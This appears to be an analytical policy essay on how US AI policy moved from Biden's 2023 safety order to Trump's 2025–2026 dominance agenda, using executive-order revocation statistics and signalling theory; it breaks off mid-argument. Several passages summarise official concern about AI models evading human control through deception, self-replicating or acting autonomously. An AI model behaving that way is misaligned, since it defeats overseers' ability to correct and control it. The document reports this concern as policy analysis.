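# What the 2025 US turn from AI safety to AI dominance shows about earlier official talk of AI risk

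## The reversal in outline

Between 2023 and 2025 the United States government changed the way it talked about artificial intelligence. The title of President Joe Biden's main order on AI began with the word "Safe", and his officials said government had to help manage the technology's dangers. Donald Trump cancelled that order on the day he returned to office in January 2025, and three days later he made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy. The direction shifted again in June 2026, when Trump asked AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models before release. In November he announced that he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, would set up "joint guardrails".

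The sequence raises the question of how far the earlier warnings expressed what the American government believed. Risk language is what officials say, and write in official documents, about the harms AI may cause. It can differ from what the government does about those harms. An administration can drop the warnings and keep the tests, or let the tests lapse while it continues to issue warnings. Belief also doesn't settle whether a danger exists, since a government can be wrong about a danger whether it sincerely fears it or dismisses it.

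### Terms and institutions

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal departments and agencies, based on powers that the Constitution or an act of Congress already gives the president. Congress does not vote on it, so a successor who has the same powers can cancel it with a signature. In his order, Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute, to compel companies to share safety test results for AI systems above a certain threshold (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Trump could withdraw that requirement without changing the statute.

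A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Each administration had to turn this loose idea into a category that officials could apply, and they did so differently. The Biden administration used the term "dual-use foundation model". *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published in the Federal Register, defined this as a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), was trained on broad data, works across many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses.

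Trump's June 2026 order uses the term "covered frontier model", which it defines by skill at cyber operations, with no size requirement. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence and defends sensitive government networks, decides which models qualify through a classified benchmarking process (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

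Loss of control means an AI system acting outside human direction or oversight in a way that people cannot readily correct. It differs from misuse, in which a person directs the system toward a harmful goal and it complies. The definition in Biden's 2023 order listed three examples of dangerous ability: help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The third is the closest the definition comes to loss of control.

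The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, its job was to work with private companies, track advances at the frontier, and ensure that commercial releases did not enable misuse, for instance by making biological weapons easier to design. Its work included pre-release testing, in which the government evaluates a model before its wide release, but this required the companies' consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after their public release. The agreements did not cover other frontier companies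 or provide for making the testing public.

The Commerce Department announced AISI the week Biden signed his order, and many people treat the institute as the order's creation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, pointed out that the department had set it up under powers it already had. So the institute outlived the order, though it lost much of its stated justification.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

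- July 2023: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies made public pledges on AI safety to the Biden White House and welcomed oversight by third parties. A further round of pledges followed in September.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which laid down eight principles for federal AI policy and gave agencies across the government work to do on AI's risks and uses.
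- 20 January 2025: On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. He did it through a single order that cancelled a long list of Biden's actions, as the law firm Wiley Rein set out in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025).
- 23 January 2025: Trump signed a replacement order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". In the text published by the Federal Register (2025), he told his advisers to write an action plan and to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order.
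- 11 February 2025: Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not about AI safety.
- June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.
- 23 July 2025: The White House published its AI Action Plan, the document that Trump had ordered in January, and made American dominance in the technology its goal.
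- 2 June 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government access to covered frontier models for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. Developers may decline, and the order creates no licensing requirement.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight.
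- 4 October 2026: Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", as reported in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, and the group has 120 days to report to him on AI's risks.

Congress passed none of these measures. Each is an act of the executive branch or a promise by companies, and a later president could reverse any of the government's steps much as Trump reversed Biden's. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the new task force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. On legislation, the accord's signatories wrote only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super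 intelligence' accord*.

The "super intelligence" in the last two entries has been the American government's term for AI since September 2026. On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered the executive branch to use "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the order does not apply to earlier regulations, contracts or presidential actions. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. A phrase such as "AI safety" may now be missing from a federal document because of the new house style, whatever its drafters think about safety.

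### Three readings

On the shallow reading, Biden-era officials did not hold the stated concern firmly enough to pay for it or make it last.

On the partisan reading, the concern was sincere but belonged to one party, so it left with that party.

On the preserved reading, officials of both parties accepted some of the stated risks, and these survived under other names, chiefly "security".

These readings can all be true at once, each of a different risk. In the official texts, "AI risk" covered many things. The opening section of Biden's order listed fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, stifled competition and threats to national security, and the definition quoted above added deception of the people meant to be in control. In one hypothetical distribution, discrimination may have been one party's concern, both parties may have worried about cyberattacks, and loss of control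 may have been included in a definition without much conviction. Another distribution may fit the evidence better. For any single risk the readings compete, because a concern that both parties held cannot have left office with one of them. The evidence therefore has to come risk by risk, since a verdict on the reversal as a whole would hide the differences between risks.

### Why the answer matters abroad

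Other governments have to decide how much weight to give American statements about AI. Students of international politics call a statement or act a costly signal if making or abandoning it would hurt the sender, which makes it more informative than words alone. A warning that a new president can drop within hours, with little harm to himself, looks like a weak signal. It may still have expressed a real and widely shared belief, and a foreign ministry that misjudges this will either trust promises that do not last or pass up agreements that would have lasted.

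Chinese analysts have followed the American policy changes closely. Writing about Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai argued that its significance depends on the course of policy since his return to office. They began with the revocation of January 2025, which they described as the dismantling of constraints left by the previous administration, followed by a move from governing risk to growth through innovation. A university centre does not speak for the Chinese government, but its account shows that informed people in China read new American documents partly in light of this episode.

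The US and Chinese governments also discuss the risks with each other directly, as they did under Biden. On 10 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for joint work to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI.

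An outsider would find it hard to tell how firm any of this is. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the understanding on military decisions appeared in no written statement after the talks. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump gave no details of what his "joint guardrails" would contain, when negotiators would settle them or how they would apply. In September, after his previous meeting with Xi, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails at all, because he wanted to preserve the American lead. So Xi's advisers have to weigh doubts about Trump as well as his successor.

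Those advisers would draw a different conclusion from each of the three readings. If American concern about a given risk was shallow, they should discount what Washington says about it, whoever is president. If the concern was partisan, what Washington says has some value until the next change of party, and a Chinese negotiator should consider how soon the next election is before giving anything in return. If both parties hold the concern, an agreement on that risk has a fair chance of surviving an election, even if the next administration renames it.

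## What Biden-era documents said about AI risk

The Biden White House set out its view of AI risk mainly in four texts. In July 2023 it published pledges from seven AI companies. Executive Order 14110 followed on 30 October, and two days later Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech on AI at the US embassy in London. In October 2024 Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, a directive to departments including those for defence, intelligence and foreign affairs.

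Harris's speech bound nobody, and the companies signed the pledges by choice. The order and the memorandum instructed federal agencies, and parts of the order also applied to private companies. A risk that appears in similar words in all four texts was probably a well-established concern in the White House. If a risk appears only in passing, probably fewer people were pressing for action on it, or nobody knew what to tell the agencies to do about it.

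### Purpose and principles of Executive Order 14110

Biden opened the order by saying that AI holds "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". He argued that responsible use could make the world more prosperous and secure, while irresponsible use could cause a range of social harms and endanger the nation. The country therefore had to reduce the risks to get the benefits, he said, and government would need the help of business, universities and civil society. In the second paragraph, also on the order's first page in the Federal Register, he gave leadership as a further reason to act, writing that the speed of AI's progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment".

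Section 2 has eight principles, which agencies had to follow when they carried out the order:

- (a) AI must be safe and secure. This calls for testing before and after release, attention to biological, cyber and infrastructure dangers, and labels on AI-generated content.
- (b) The government should promote innovation and competition, train Americans in AI skills, attract foreign talent and protect small developers from dominant firms.
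- (c) Workers need a say in how employers use AI, including through collective bargaining.
- (d) AI policy must advance equity and civil rights.
- (e) Existing consumer protection law applies to AI, especially in fields such as health care, finance and housing.
- (f) Agencies must protect privacy and civil liberties.
- (g) The government must manage the risks of its own use of AI and hire people who understand the technology.
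- (h) The United States should lead the world in AI, which includes building safeguards with other countries.

Only principle (a) deals with weapons and large-scale attacks. Four of the eight, (c) to (f), are about work, fairness, consumers and privacy. Someone who read only the principles could easily take the order for a civil rights and consumer document with a security clause at the front.

### Three dangers in one definition

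Section 3(k), which defines "dual-use foundation model", contains the detailed language about catastrophe. It lists three dangers after the words "such as by", so they are examples and other dangers could also count.

The first example is a model that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, obtain or use them. The wording focuses on the number of people who could attempt such an attack, since experts have other ways to learn. The cyber example covers models that enable powerful attacks on many kinds of target by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws.

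The remaining example, the evasion of human control through deception, does not specify who or what does the evading. The words "human control" suggest that it is the model itself, but a lawyer could also apply the clause to a person who uses a model to hide something from regulators, because the drafters did not rule that out.

### The reporting duty

The definition had its main practical effect in section 4.2. Biden gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or that showed an intent to develop one. The companies had to report on three matters, and to keep doing so:

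- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected that work against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights (the numbers that determine what a trained model produces), and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done about those results.

Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The duty's stated purpose in the order is to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". This treats AI as a supply that defence and critical infrastructure depend on, and the reports as a way to check that the supply is sound. Safety testing therefore rested on a national security law well before any official proposed replacing the word "safety" with "security".

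A company cannot know for certain before training what a model will be able to do, so the order used computing power, which can be measured in advance, as a stand-in. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as genetic code, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Biden gave no reason in the order for the lower threshold, but it was probably set because a specialised biological model can become dangerous at a much smaller scale than a general one.

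Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where their clusters were and how much computing power they had. The cutoff was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in machines that sit in one data center and communicate at more than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster running nonstop at exactly that capacity would reach the general model threshold in about eleven and a half days and the biological one in about 17 minutes.

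Section 4.2 let officials demand information from companies, but it did not let them delay or block a release. It also did not require companies to run tests. NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming, and until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any relevant tests they had already run.

Biden used a separate power for foreign customers, based on the national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who rented their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The threshold was again 10^26 operations. This part of the order addressed the danger of what foreigners might do with American computing power.

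### How much space each risk received

The order's language falls into four strands. The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, and the page where each section begins shows roughly how much space each strand took.

| Strand | A phrase from the order | Main location | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" | Section 4, apart from 4.5 | 7 pages |
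| Loss of control | "the evasion of human control or oversight" | One item in 3(k), one phrase in 4.2 | 20 words |
| Discrimination, disinformation and jobs | "deepens discrimination and bias" | Sections 4.5 and 6 to 9 | 9 pages |
| American leadership | "allow the United States to lead in AI" | Sections 5 and 11 | 7 to 8 pages |

The purpose, principles and definitions fill another five pages or so. Section 10, on the government's own use of AI and its hiring, takes five more, and administrative provisions take the rest. The sorting involves some judgment because some sections cover several subjects. Section 5, for instance, includes measures for small businesses and climate research as well as those meant to keep the United States ahead, and section 8 covers both patient safety and discrimination. Moving such passages to other categories would change the totals by a page or two, and loss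 of control would still have far fewer pages than the other strands.

The topics that got the most space did not always come with the strongest requirements, though. In the nine pages on discrimination, disinformation and jobs, Biden mostly asked for reports, guidance and meetings. The chairman of his Council of Economic Advisers had 180 days to report on AI's effects on the labor market. The attorney general had 90 days to convene the heads of federal civil rights offices and a year to report on AI in criminal justice. Biden could only "encourage" independent regulators to consider using their powers. By contrast, the part of section 4.2 that placed duties on AI developers takes up about a page.

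### Catastrophic misuse

Section 4 of Biden's executive order required the Department of Energy to plan tools for testing whether AI systems could produce outputs that amount to nuclear, biological or chemical threats. It also gave the secretary of homeland security 180 days to assess how far AI could help people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and to send the president recommendations for regulating or overseeing the models involved. Those recommendations were to cover training, deployment and publication, so the White House was at least considering controls that went beyond reporting.

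The most concrete measure concerned synthetic DNA. Laboratories can order custom genetic sequences from commercial suppliers, and the drafters feared that AI would make this service easier to misuse. Biden ordered a framework to encourage suppliers to screen both the sequences and the customers. He also required every agency that funds life-science research to make it a condition of funding that researchers buy from suppliers who follow the framework. This put pressure on private suppliers without a new law, because federally funded laboratories are important customers.

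The same dangers had appeared three months earlier in the company pledges. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies committed to test whether their models could lower barriers to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and how well they could find and exploit software flaws. When he announced the pledges, Biden said the country had to be "clear eyed and vigilant" about emerging technologies, as quoted in WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) lists the seven original signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

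The pledges were narrower than their publicity might suggest. Where they mentioned particular models, they covered only generative models more powerful overall than the existing frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so those clauses did not apply to products the companies were already selling. The companies intended to keep the pledges until regulations covering much the same issues came into force, and the White House called the pledges "only a first step" toward binding obligations. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House described the pledges as a bridge to government action (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024 (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

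The Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) assigned AI testing to particular agencies. It made AISI the government's main point of contact with AI developers. AISI had 180 days to seek preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, for dangers including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The National Security Agency was to develop classified tests of cyber abilities within 120 days. The Department of Energy was to seek to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks, and to finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. AISI's pre-release testing was voluntary and, in the memorandum's words, "subject to private sector cooperation".

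Warnings about weapons and cyberattacks are the most consistent part of the risk language across all four texts. Their content is nearly the same whether the audience is companies, civil servants, foreign guests or intelligence agencies. This is some evidence that the concern was real inside the government, though repeating a warning takes little effort, and whether officials gave up anything to act on it is a separate question.

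### Loss of control

The order's explicit references to loss of control total 20 words. Fourteen are the clause about deception in section 3(k). The other six are in section 4.2, which required companies to report red-team results, including tests for "the possibility for self-replication or propagation", meaning that a model might copy itself or spread. That phrase was part of a list that applied only until NIST finished its guidance on testing, after which companies would report the results of tests based on whatever the guidance covered.

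No section of the order is devoted to loss of control. Biden commissioned studies of AI in biology, labor, criminal justice, and health care, each with a deadline and a responsible official, but none on whether people could keep control of advanced systems. Some of the order's general language could cover the problem, such as the principle that testing should help ensure AI systems "function as intended", but that language applies equally to a faulty tenant-screening tool.

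Loss of control also takes up little of the company pledges. The companies promised that their testing would give significant attention to topics including the ability of models to "self-replicate" and the effects of letting them use tools, such as the capacity to control physical systems. These are two lines in a document of eight commitments. Harris did not mention loss of control in London. When she spoke of threats that could "endanger the very existence of humanity", her examples were AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-formulated bioweapons, both of which need a human attacker.

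The 2024 memorandum said somewhat more about loss of control. Biden included "system autonomy" among the risks that the Commerce Department should be able to test for before release. Tests of the first two frontier models were to examine whether the models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. He also asked a group of agencies to prioritise research on AI safety, and suggested including interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs. Loss of control had earlier been part of a definition and was now part of a testing programme with a deadline, but it still took up only a few phrases, and companies could decline the tests.

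The drafters may have mentioned loss of control only briefly because they doubted the danger and included it to satisfy the people who feared it. Or they may have believed in it without knowing which agency could address it, since in 2023 the government had departments for nuclear weapons and labor but none with experience of AI systems that deceive their operators. Both phrases appear in provisions that placed duties on developers, which fits a serious concern a little better than their brevity does. Still, the text alone gives less evidence that the administration had a settled belief in loss of control than in the other risks.

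### Discrimination, disinformation and jobs

Biden's strongest personal language in the order was about discrimination. In principle (d) he wrote that his administration "cannot—and will not—tolerate" the use of AI to disadvantage people who already lack equal opportunity. The order's other passages about harm read mostly as the work of officials, with assessments and frameworks, but here he claimed that irresponsibly deployed AI systems had already reproduced existing inequities and caused new types of discrimination.

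Section 7 deals with AI in sentencing, parole, policing, public benefits, hiring and housing. In section 6, Biden asked the secretary of labor to report on how well agencies could support workers who lose their jobs to AI, and to develop principles that employers could use to limit harm to their staff. Section 4.5, on synthetic content, called for a report on methods for labelling AI-generated images and audio, and on ways to stop AI from producing child sexual abuse material and fake intimate images of real people.

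The strictest of these rules applied to the government itself. In section 10 of his executive order on AI, Biden told the White House budget office to set minimum practices for federal uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. Agencies might have to check the quality of their data, assess whether a system treated groups differently, notify the people affected and let them appeal to a person.

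Two days after Biden signed the order, Harris treated these harms as part of AI safety in a speech given the day before she attended British prime minister Rishi Sunak's AI Safety Summit. She acknowledged that catastrophic threats were profound and demanded global action, and said that other threats were already causing harm and "to many people, also feel existential" (White House, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Her examples were an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether each case was not existential for the person or family concerned, and asked the same about disinformation and democracy.

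Harris used these cases to define AI safety as addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities and institutions. Reuters quoted part of that phrase in its headline, *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI* (2023). She announced the creation of AISI in the same speech, so the public first heard of the institute from an official who had just used "safety" to cover both wrongful imprisonment and bioweapons.

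Harris's central point is reasonable. Telling a person wronged by an algorithm that the word "safety" belongs to larger dangers does not help them, and a government can work on both. But an existential threat usually means a threat to humanity's survival, and the harms in her examples, however grave, are of another kind. Using "AI safety" to cover all of them gave politicians who objected to federal work on bias or disinformation a reason to reject the phrase, whatever they thought about bioweapons. Trump's officials later rejected "AI safety", and their rejection is hard to interpret without knowing which of these risks they had in mind.

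The 2024 memorandum defines its terms more exactly. "AI safety" means reducing harm to individuals and society from AI's malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents and unintended behaviour. "AI security" means protecting AI systems, including their data and models, from attack, theft and damage. The memorandum also kept Harris's broad scope, since the Commerce Department's voluntary tests were to address privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate.

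### American leadership before "dominance"

American leadership was a goal throughout Biden's texts, although Trump's officials presented their own policy as a turn toward winning. Biden promised in the order to bring the world's AI talent to the United States, "not just to study, but to stay", and its section on innovation opens with measures to attract that talent. The order directed agencies to speed up visas for AI specialists. It also directed the National Science Foundation to start a pilot program to share computing power and data with researchers, and to set up at least four new AI research institutes. The Department of Energy aimed to train 500 new researchers by 2025. Section 11 is titled "Strengthening American Leadership Abroad".

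Officials also described the safety measures as a form of leadership. The White House fact sheet *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) said that Harris's London announcements "demonstrate U.S. leadership on AI". By July 2024 the White House was saying that the order was meant to ensure that "America leads the way" in both seizing AI's promise and managing its risks.

The memorandum put more emphasis on rivals. The order had required the document, which runs to nearly 40 pages, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. Its first objective is for the United States to lead the world's development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Biden warned that a government that failed to adopt AI quickly and responsibly would risk "losing ground to strategic competitors", who were "working hard to catch up". He declared it a national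 security priority to let highly skilled foreigners enter and work in the country. He also told his staff to coordinate efforts to speed up permits for data centers and the power lines that serve them, and ordered intelligence officials to identify where foreign actors could disrupt the AI supply chain.

In this passage, falling behind had become one of the risks of AI. In *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, Castro (2024) read the memorandum as proof that the administration took the threat of losing a global AI race seriously. He approved of its message about competition, which suggests that people who wanted a more competitive policy could already find much to like in Biden's policy.

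The move to "dominance" in January 2025 was therefore partly a change of emphasis. Biden's administration had already aimed to stay ahead of other countries, and Trump's replacement order kept "American Leadership" in its title. Biden's order used "dominant" to describe large companies whose market power he wanted to check, not the country's place in the world.

Biden's idea of leadership was broader than the word "dominance", which covers only the margin over rivals. In principle (h) he wrote that leadership "is not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes", because it also means building safeguards and promoting them abroad. A year later he wrote in the memorandum that success depends on both the preeminence of American technology and American leadership in developing global norms. Biden had even included "our competitors" among the nations with which the government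 would promote principles of AI safety and security. Trump took a position close to this in November 2026, when he announced joint guardrails with Xi.

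## What revoking an executive order can prove

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The revocation is much better evidence on some questions about the earlier official concern with AI risk than on others. Inferring that the concern was shallow because the order was revoked so soon treats these separate questions as one.

### Four questions about a warning

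Suppose an official warns that AI could help an amateur make a biological weapon. A listener can ask about:

- sincerity: whether the official meant it;
- acceptance: whether the other party agreed;
- entrenchment: whether the government built the concern into laws, budgets or offices that outlast one president;
- truth: whether AI really could do this.

Almost any combination of answers is possible. The shallow reading is mainly a claim about sincerity and entrenchment, while the partisan and preserved readings differ over acceptance. None of the three readings depends on whether the warning was true.

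When a new president from the other party has to decide whether to keep a policy, what he does is direct evidence of whether it has been accepted. It is also direct evidence of how entrenched the policy is, because it shows whether anything stopped him from ending it. In his first term, Trump tried and failed to end the Obama administration's programme for immigrants who had come to the country as children. *Executive Action That Lasts*, a statistical study of executive orders, includes this among its cases of lasting presidential action. Nothing comparable prevented him from revoking the AI order.

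Biden's officials had made up their minds and spoken before Trump revoked the order, so the revocation doesn't show whether they were sincere. If they did little to protect their policy from the next president, that could count against them, but the evidence would be what they did in office, which anyone can examine without reference to Trump. Failure to achieve a goal is also poor evidence that someone didn't want it. Barack Obama, for example, ordered the closure of the prison at Guantánamo Bay on his second day as president and never managed it.

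The revocation is even weaker evidence about whether AI is dangerous. The same order revoked Biden's 2021 order on the climate crisis, which was no evidence about whether the climate was warming. A president's decision might be somewhat informative about a danger if he had first studied secret evidence and found it weak. But Trump signed the order on his first day, and only then told his advisers to review what agencies had done under Biden's AI order.

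### A batch of 78

In the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), Trump revoked 78 Biden actions, 67 of them executive orders and 11 presidential memoranda. The AI order is fifty-ninth on the list, between an order on Covid-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions against people who undermine peace in the West Bank.

Trump gave his reasons in two short paragraphs. He accused the previous administration of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices", citing diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy. He did not mention AI there, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" appears only in the title of the order he was revoking.

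An order's place on the list is weak evidence of any particular objection to it. Six of the cancelled orders set out who takes charge when the head of a department, such as Agriculture, or of a White House office cannot serve. Biden signed about 160 executive orders in four years, judging by their serial numbers, so Trump cancelled roughly two in five at once. He cancelled a second batch in March with the White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025).

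Trump's January list of revoked orders leaves out two that Biden signed in his last week in office, one on building infrastructure for AI and another on cybersecurity. The list does include an order of 16 January 2025 on hiring former AmeriCorps volunteers, so Trump's staff had looked at Biden's final days. They may have overlooked the other two or not yet decided about them, but either way they did not revoke every Biden order that dealt with AI. Leaving an order in place in January did not mean endorsing it, however. According to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, which reproduces notes to the US Code, Trump revoked the infrastructure order on 23 July 2025, the day he published his AI Action Plan.

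Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI immediately, but he told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind. The review covered the October 2024 memorandum on AI, which was less well known than the order but contained the most detailed plans for testing frontier models.

### The review that followed

Revoking an executive order withdraws the president's instructions, but it does not automatically undo what agencies did while they were in force, such as issuing guidance, hiring staff or signing agreements with companies. Trump dealt with that work three days after revoking Biden's order, in *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025). He wrote that he was revoking "certain existing AI policies and directives", but he cancelled none by name and referred to Biden's order as already revoked.

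He gave the job to three advisers, for science and technology, AI and cryptocurrency, and national security. They had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever was or might be inconsistent with the new policy of American dominance, or an obstacle to it. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". If a change could not take effect at once, officials had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise, "as necessary", its two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

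A Biden-era programme could continue if Trump's advisers thought it compatible with dominance. Some of Biden's measures clearly served that aim. The American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA 2025) could not tell whether the review would end the visa and parole policies that agencies had adopted for skilled foreigners. There could have been the same doubt about model testing, which an official seeking dominance might see as a burden on companies or as protection for them.

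Trump's stated purpose gives some hint of what he objected to. He wrote that the country must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". This fits the passages on equity in Biden's order. He made no similar remark about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, but his silence doesn't show that he accepted those concerns. The decisions that came out of the review are better evidence than the batch revocation, because each required somebody to consider a particular programme. They appear in the later history of the testing institute and in the Action Plan.

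### How long executive orders last

Whether a revocation is surprising depends partly on how often presidents revoke orders. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) used survival analysis, a statistical method for studying how long things last, to examine orders revoked between 1937 and 2013. She related an order's lifespan to its features and to the political climate it later faced. Orders made during conflict between the branches of government last longer. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower attributed this to their higher quality and broader consensus.

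*Between Two Fires*, a manuscript that builds on Thrower's article, covers 2,951 non-ceremonial orders from 1955 to 2013. Presidents revoked 972 of them, or 32.9 percent, and the average chance of revocation in any one year was 1.1 percent. Presidents were most likely to revoke orders far from their own ideological position. The odds of revocation were 86 percent lower when the other party controlled Congress than when the president's own party did, presumably because a hostile Congress can retaliate.

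*Executive Action That Lasts* extends the data to nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021. It estimates that an order has an 11 percent chance of being revoked in the next full presidential term, and that the chance rises by about 4.5 percentage points if the next president comes from the other party.

The average rate of 1.1 percent a year over half a century is a poor guide to January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's AI order. At that rate, an order would have less than a 2 percent chance of ending within fifteen months, as Biden's did. But George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's in his, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's on taking office in 2017. The 67 orders Trump revoked in one day in 2025 were well outside that range, although Ronald Reagan had cancelled more than 360 at once in 1986, most of them long out of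 use.

Biden signed the AI order while Republicans controlled the House of Representatives, and orders signed under divided government tend to last. But most other factors suggested that this one would not. The order was long and prominent, and the research associates both qualities with a higher risk of change. Trump came from the other party, his party controlled both houses of Congress in January 2025, and he had promised during the campaign to repeal the order.

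Revocation rates also vary with the kind of order. *Executive Action That Lasts* reports that presidents revoked 21 percent of orders that directly dispose of government property or people, by selling land, moving equipment or assigning assets to a purpose, and 30 percent of all others. The second group includes orders that set up a commission or request recommendations, even if the recommendations later lead to something permanent. Much of Biden's AI order consisted of requests for reports, guidance and plans, which a successor can cancel without taking anything apart. *Persistent Unilateral Action*, which models presidential policy mathematically, shows that an order can also last by strengthening the groups that benefit from it, which weakens later opposition. The AI order was in force for only fifteen months, which left little time for that.

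Revoking an order can also change less than it appears to. In 2015 Obama recalled certain military equipment, including tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers, from local police forces. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the Defense Department had scrapped much of the recalled equipment, and the revocation did not change what police forces received. It still let Trump show his supporters that he had rejected Obama's policy. A president can want that political benefit whatever he thinks of the policy itself.

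Revoking a whole order does not show that a president rejects every part of it. Revocation is a yes-or-no decision, which is simpler than negotiating a rewrite among agencies. According to *Between Two Fires*, fewer than 1 percent of amendments to executive orders between 1949 and 2013 essentially rewrote the order. A president who liked a third of Biden's order and disliked the rest would probably have revoked all of it and put the parts he liked into a new document of his own.

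### Cheap talk and costly signals

For decades, scholars of war have studied the same problem of inferring intentions from actions. Governments want to know what their rivals intend, and rivals have reasons to lie. The political scientist James Fearon built a simple model of this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. One state decides how much to demand from another without knowing how willing the other is to fight. Before the demand, the second state may announce which interests it would fight for.

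If a state gives up nothing by making the announcement, the announcement has no effect. Suppose the first state demanded less whenever it heard a tough announcement. Then every state, however timid, would make one, and the first state would learn nothing. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Fearon's historical case is July 1914, when the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that his country would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders knew that Russia would want to sound firm whether or not it was, so the statement did little to change their minds.

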